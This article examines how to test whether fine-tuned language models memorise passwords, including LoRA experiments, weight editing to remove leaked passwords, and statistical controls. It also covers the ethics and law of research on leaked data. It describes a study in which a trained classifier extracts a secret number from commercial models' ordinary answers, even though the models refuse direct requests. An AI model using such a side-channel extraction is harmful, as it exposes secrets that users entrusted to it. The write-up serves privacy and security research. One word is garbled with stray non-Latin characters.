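A shop that trains a model on its support chats can test whether the model might repeat a customer's password by putting known passwords into the training data and counting how many the model later produces. Marinelli and Eckhoff (2025), in *Leaking LoRa*, did this with passwords from a real leak and recovered 37 of 200. The count is hard to interpret because the model might have produced some of those passwords without the extra training, and it may have memorised others that the test missed.

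### Thirty-seven of two hundred

Marinelli and Eckhoff fine-tuned Facebook's 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model on customer-support messages mixed with the first 200 passwords from the RockYou leak. Each password followed a customer's request and the shop's reply, in a sentence that introduced it as the customer's credential.

They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which is much cheaper than retraining all of a model's weights. LoRA leaves a weight matrix *W* as it is and learns two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product it adds:

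$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million numbers, while *A* and *B* together might contain only 33,000. Marinelli and Eckhoff deliberately overtrained the model, using 200 passes through the training data, to make the passwords easier to retrieve. They then gave it the start of the credential sentence and counted the passwords it produced.

They then tried to remove the passwords by editing the weights. To decide where, they compared the model's internal activity on the real passwords with its activity on slightly altered ones, and picked the layer they judged most closely associated with passwords. Their edit was based on ROME, a method that treats part of a layer as a lookup table in which an input pattern, the key *k*, retrieves an output pattern, the value *v*. The edit adds a multiple of the product of these two vectors to the layer's weights:

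$$W'' = W' + \alpha\, v k^{\top}$$

The number α sets the strength of the edit. ROME normally rewrites one fact at a time. Marinelli and Eckhoff averaged the keys and values over all the password sentences, so their edit acted on what those sentences had in common rather than on any particular password.

| Model | Passwords recovered | Next-token accuracy on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original OPT | Not tested | 40% |
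| After fine-tuning | 37 | Not reported |
| After a strong edit | 0 | 10% |
| Strong edit, then training on Wikipedia text | Not reported | 19% |
| After an edit one-tenth as strong | 5 | 32% |

The zero is weaker evidence that removal worked than it looks. A model that gets only 10% of tokens right may fail to write passwords for the same reason it fails at nearly everything else. The accuracy figures are also rough because they come from a handful of passages, and the fine-tuning could have caused some of the fall from 40%. Further training raised accuracy to 19%, but Marinelli and Eckhoff did not report whether any passwords came back.

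### What the model may have known already

The usual RockYou list starts with the most popular passwords. Many of the first 200 are first names, everyday words or simple runs of digits, and they appear all over the web in word lists and articles about bad passwords, so OPT had probably been trained on many of them before Marinelli and Eckhoff fine-tuned it. Copying a published list of common passwords would "recover" most of the 200 without a model.

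The experiment did not include the same test on the original OPT as a control. This would have been easy with LoRA, since removing *BA* restores the original model. Without that control, the results don't show how many of the 37 passwords the model learned from the support chats.

The test could also have understated memorisation. Every password followed the same opening words, so a model that always chose its most probable continuation would give the same answer each time. To get 37 different passwords, Marinelli and Eckhoff must have varied the prompt or let the model choose at random, but they don't say which, or how many attempts they made. If the model had learned all 200 passwords perfectly and was equally likely to write any of them, about 41 random attempts would produce 37 different passwords on average, and a few thousand would produce all 200.

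Overtraining makes the result even harder to apply to a real shop. Marinelli and Eckhoff argue that it reflects the risks of deployment more accurately, but a company would rarely train a model on its chats 200 times. In Speicher and colleagues' experiments, a model of similar size memorised a string of 1,024 random letters in 29 passes. A test with 200 passes can show that a leak is possible, but not how likely it is after ordinary training.

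Even if the model had memorised a password, an attacker could do little with it, because the training sentences did not link it to a customer. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that some customer uses a very common password. A more realistic test would assign each password to an invented customer and check whether the model gives the right password for each name.

### What a sound test needs

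Luo and colleagues show how much guessing can inflate a count of leaks. They measured how much of each email address or phone number the prompt already gave away, dividing the length of the longest run of characters the two shared by the length of the address or number. By the same measure, a prompt that mentions a customer called Marta gives away five of the seven characters in the password marta84, or 0.71, ignoring capitals.

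The 527 email addresses that Luo and colleagues' largest model completed correctly had an average overlap with the prompt of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for those it got wrong. The model completed almost none correctly when the overlap was below 0.5. When the overlap was high, it could also complete addresses that had not been in its training data. They did not study fine-tuning, so their finding that true memorisation is rare may not hold for a model trained repeatedly on support chats. Tests with passwords also need to control for popularity, because a popular password is easy to guess even if it has nothing in common with the prompt.

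A tester might fine-tune a model on 200 leaked passwords and recover 40, a raw recovery rate of 20%. If the original model, given the same prompts and number of attempts, produces 30 of those 40 and none of the other 160, fine-tuning is needed to explain only ten of the recoveries.

The model may also have memorised some of the 30 that it could have guessed anyway. If *g* is the share the original model produces and *m* is the share memorised, and memorisation is equally likely for easy and hard passwords, the total recovery rate *r* is

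$$r = g + (1-g)\,m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{0.20 - 0.15}{1 - 0.15} \approx 5.9\%$$

Random sampling could produce a small difference between two models. If fine-tuning had no effect, each password that only one model produced would be equally likely to come from either, and all ten would come from the fine-tuned model about once in a thousand such tests. If the original model had also produced eight passwords that the fine-tuned one missed, a count of ten against eight would be no evidence of a leak.

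The original model is not quite a fair comparison, because fine-tuning also teaches a model to put a password at that point in the sentence. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) describes a stricter method, which compares the model with a second one trained without the text being tested. The tester could fine-tune a second copy of the original model on the same chats, but with 200 other passwords of similar popularity. If that copy produces 36 of the first 200 passwords, which it never saw in the chats, only four of the first model's 40 are still evidence of memorisation. The tester can then test the first model on the second set, so that every password is in the training data once and held out once.

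Testers should also break down results by how common the passwords are. The next table does this for the invented result and adds 100 random strings of similar length that the tester planted in the same chats.

| Strings in the training data | Number | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Memorised, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very common passwords | 100 | 28 | 31 | 4% |
| Less common passwords | 100 | 2 | 9 | 7% |
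| Random strings | 100 | 0 | 8 | 8% |

In the raw counts, very common passwords appear to leak more than three times as readily as the others. After the correction for guessing, there is no sign of this, and the remaining differences are small enough to be due to chance. The random strings need no correction, because a model has practically no chance of guessing one. Comparisons between passwords of different lengths need the same correction, preferably with length counted in tokens.

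### One wrong character

A tester must also decide what counts as recovery. A password with one wrong character is useless as it stands, unlike a sentence with one wrong word, so an exact-match test gives it the same score as a completely wrong answer.

But a near miss can leave very few possibilities. If exactly *k* characters are wrong in a string of *n* characters drawn from an alphabet of *a* symbols, the number of candidates for the true string is

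$$\binom{n}{k}(a-1)^k$$

The table applies this to the sixteen random characters of an access key, which have 95 bits of source entropy.

| Wrong characters | Candidates | Bits still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 976 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 446,520 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 127 million | 26.9 |

A login page that limits failed attempts would probably stop someone with 976 candidate passwords, but someone who can check guesses offline would try them all almost instantly. Passwords that people choose themselves offer even less protection after a near miss, because the mistake is often easy to spot, and anyone who recovers mossyKettke83 will try mossyKettle83 next.

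Exact match is still worth reporting because it shows what an attacker can use immediately. The number of guesses an attacker still needs, compared with the number needed without the model, is more informative. The average share of correct characters is a poor substitute because it gives the same 50% score to a model that gets half the characters right in every password, which reveals no working login, and to one that gets half the passwords completely right and the rest completely wrong.

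A rule that is too lenient causes the opposite problem. Luo and colleagues count an email address as recovered if it appears anywhere in the model's output. That is reasonable for a long address, but if somebody's password is marta, the same rule would count it as recovered when a reply greets a customer called Marta.

### Secrets with a known chance

Testers can avoid many of these difficulties by inventing the secrets. If they generate theस्ट्रings randomly, as with canaries, they can calculate the exact probability of a lucky guess, and the strings cannot have been on the web before. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) uses random numbers to study a leak from a model's context (the text it is currently processing) rather than from its weights.

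Fairoze and colleagues gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them not to reveal it. All eight refused every one of 160 direct requests. The researchers then made ordinary requests that did not mention the secret, and passed the answers to a separate program. They had trained this program on the same model's answers while it was protecting other numbers that they had chosen.

For four-digit secrets, the program identified all four digits correctly in 82% of cases with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.01% for blind guessing. Luck cannot explain this result, because blind guessing would average only 0.01 correct answers across the roughly 100 secrets tested. However, the 82% comes from the best combination of model, request and program, and picking the best of many results usually exaggerates an effect.

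Gemini 3.1 Pro's best result was 44%. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano never did better than chance with four digits or more. Requests that called for numbers led to the most leakage, and open-ended requests led to almost none.

The program trained on at most about 900 of the 10,000 possible four-digit numbers, so it could have learned fewer than one in ten of the test secrets in advance. There are only 100 possible two-digit numbers, and its training probably included them all. The 100% recovery of two-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore less impressive, although the program still had to identify which of the 100 was the secret.

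Fairoze and colleagues also ran a control that tests with leaked passwords tend to lack. They put several numbers of the same length in the context and told the model to protect only one. The program recovered the protected number far more often than chance and the others no more often than chance, so recovery seems to depend on the instruction to keep a number secret as well as on the number's presence in the context.

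The proposed explanation is that a model told to protect a number avoids writing it, which distorts its other answers. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of digits recovered rose from 5% under a brief instruction to 64% under an emphatic one. Across the eight models, those that avoided the secret more also leaked more. That correlation mostly reflects the gap between the models that leaked and those that hardly did, and it is too weak to rank the models that leaked. The models probably avoided similar numbers too, because the absence of a single number out of 10,000 would be hard to notice in a few lists.

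Fairoze and colleagues scored the attack on whether it recovered the whole number, how many single digits it got right, and how many bits of uncertainty remained. With two-digit secrets, the program was always right for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 2.06 bits of uncertainty remained for one and 0.54 for the other, because the score in bits also penalises the program for being unsure of a correct answer. With eight-digit secrets, it recovered up to 41% of the digits, compared with 10% by chance. The leading digits leaked most, and knowing only the first would still leave ten million possibilities.

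These results are strong evidence that a model can leak a short secret without stating it, but they don't measure how often passwords leak. The secrets contained only digits, the program was given their length, and each model was told to protect a particular value. Fairoze and colleagues note that the structure of real secrets could make them easier or harder to recover. A model may also behave quite differently when a customer's password merely appears somewhere in a long chat.

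### The argument over stolen data

The people who chose real passwords never agreed to take part in research, so using their passwords raises a problem that using random digits doesn't. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026) points out that studies of leaked passwords also benefit from the work of malicious actors.

Researchers usually reply that the harm has already happened. *Universal Neural-Cracking-Machines* (2023), which presents a program that models people's password choices, argues for example that the passwords were already online, that services that warn people about leaks already listed the accounts, and that the research could not be done any other way. *Empirical Analysis of Password Reuse and Modification across Online Service* (2017) adds that ignoring the data might give attackers an advantage over researchers who work on defences.

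In *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin*, Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues (2017) examine the arguments for using leaked data in 28 papers on passwords and other leaked material. They reject the claim that anything done with public data is ethical, since a new analysis can identify people who were previously hard to find. They also reject the claim that earlier use of the same data by others justifies using it again. They find more merit in the claim that a study does no additional harm, provided that the researchers identify nobody and store the data securely.

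That condition can be hard to meet. *Universal Neural-Cracking-Machines* used only passwords that had leaked as readable text. The 2017 study of password reuse collected 107 leaks with nearly 500 million passwords, and its researchers spent a week cracking the ones that were still hashed. Their ethics board approved the project, but cracking a hash produces a readable password that may not have been public before. Boustead and Herr, in *Analyzing the Ethical Implications of Research Using Leaked Data*, recommend judging the risks by how the data originally became public, which would help to distinguish passwords leaked as readable text from those that researchers cracked.

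Whether a study needs stolen data also depends on its question. Thomas and colleagues describe two researchers who refused to use a stolen copy of the crowdfunding site Patreon, partly because they could collect what they needed from its public pages. A test of whether a model memorises strings can usually use other data, so necessity is a much weaker argument for using stolen passwords there than in a study of how people choose passwords, which has few good alternatives to real ones.

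Printing or training on a password that thousands of people share exposes nobody in particular, but it is a poor test of memorisation because a model can easily guess it. A rare password is better evidence, but it is more likely to contain a name or a birthday and to belong to one person who still uses it.

*Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) illustrates the underlying disagreement with an invented case. Thieves publish a recruitment company's records, the job applicants ask everyone to delete them, and a research group wants to keep a copy to check whether the company's software discriminates. Someone who judges actions by their consequences would weigh the benefit to future applicants against the harm. Someone who puts people's rights first would refuse, because a good outcome does not override the applicants' right to privacy. Stolen passwords are a milder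 case, but nobody asks the owners, so their wishes are usually unknown.

### Ethics boards and the law

Ethics boards have offered little consistent guidance. Of the 28 papers that Thomas and colleagues reviewed, 24 did not mention a board. Two had approval, both because the researchers also surveyed people. Two had exemptions, on the grounds that they involved no human subjects or no identifiable information. Thomas and colleagues call the lack of human subjects an artificial distinction, since the data record what people did.

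A university office decided that *The Silent Spill* (2026), a study of sensitive information in public collections of web links, did not need formal review because the links were publicly accessible. *Ethical conundrums* (2025) reports that researchers and ethics committees lack both formal and informal guidance on hacked data.

*Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?* (2021) argues that such research is lawful at first sight if the researchers had no part in the hack, but that this does not make it ethical. The law varies by country. In the EU, the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a consultation draft, allow researchers to rely on a legitimate interest in using personal data if that interest outweighs the risks to the people concerned. Under the draft, researchers should use anonymised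 data where they can, and directly identifying data only where strictly necessary.

Stricter rules cover data on sensitive subjects such as health and political opinions. Researchers may use such data if people have clearly made it public themselves, but the EDPB does not extend this exception to data that a third party posted. The exception would therefore not cover a password that a thief published, if the password reveals its owner's illness.

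US law depends more on intent. In its 2020 guidance for security companies, the Department of Justice explains that many federal laws on stolen passwords apply only to someone who intends to commit a further crime. Knowingly buying another party's stolen data without permission still carries some legal risk. The department recommends keeping records that show a legitimate purpose, because investigators may at first be unable to tell a researcher from a criminal.

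### Safeguards and substitutes

The usual safeguards limit who can see the data and what researchers do with them. *The Silent Spill* kept its collection on an encrypted disk that only one person could physically access. It never tried the keys it found, and it studied password-reset links by creating similar ones for the researchers' own accounts. Murray and Malone printed none of the leaked passwords in their paper, because the owners might still be using them. Thomas and colleagues also favour sharing data under a written agreement, so that other researchers can check a result without the data being made public, but only four of the papers they reviewed discussed this.

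Training a language model on leaked passwords calls for an extra precaution, because the model's weights may then contain a copy of the passwords, and publishing them could spread the leak further. Publishing only the LoRA matrices, a small fraction of the model's size, could do the same. Researchers can publish the code and the totals and keep the trained weights private.

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to plant invented text. *Planting and Mitigating Memorized Content in Predictive-Text Language Models* (2022) did this with made-up sentences that had sensitive endings. Random strings can replace access keys with almost no loss of realism, since real keys are random too.

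Passwords that people choose are harder to imitate. A tester could generate strings like marta84 by picking first names and digits uniformly at random, so that every string has a known probability. A model might still favour common names, so the tester would need to compare these strings with others generated the same way but kept out of the training data. The generated passwords would also be less varied than real ones, and the invented passwords in *When Intelligence Fails* probably have the same flaw.

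Asking a language model to write the passwords would be worse, because it may repeat the same few. Researchers can also ask volunteers to make up passwords for a study, which solves the problem of consent. But according to *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, researchers have feared that such passwords would be worse data than real ones.
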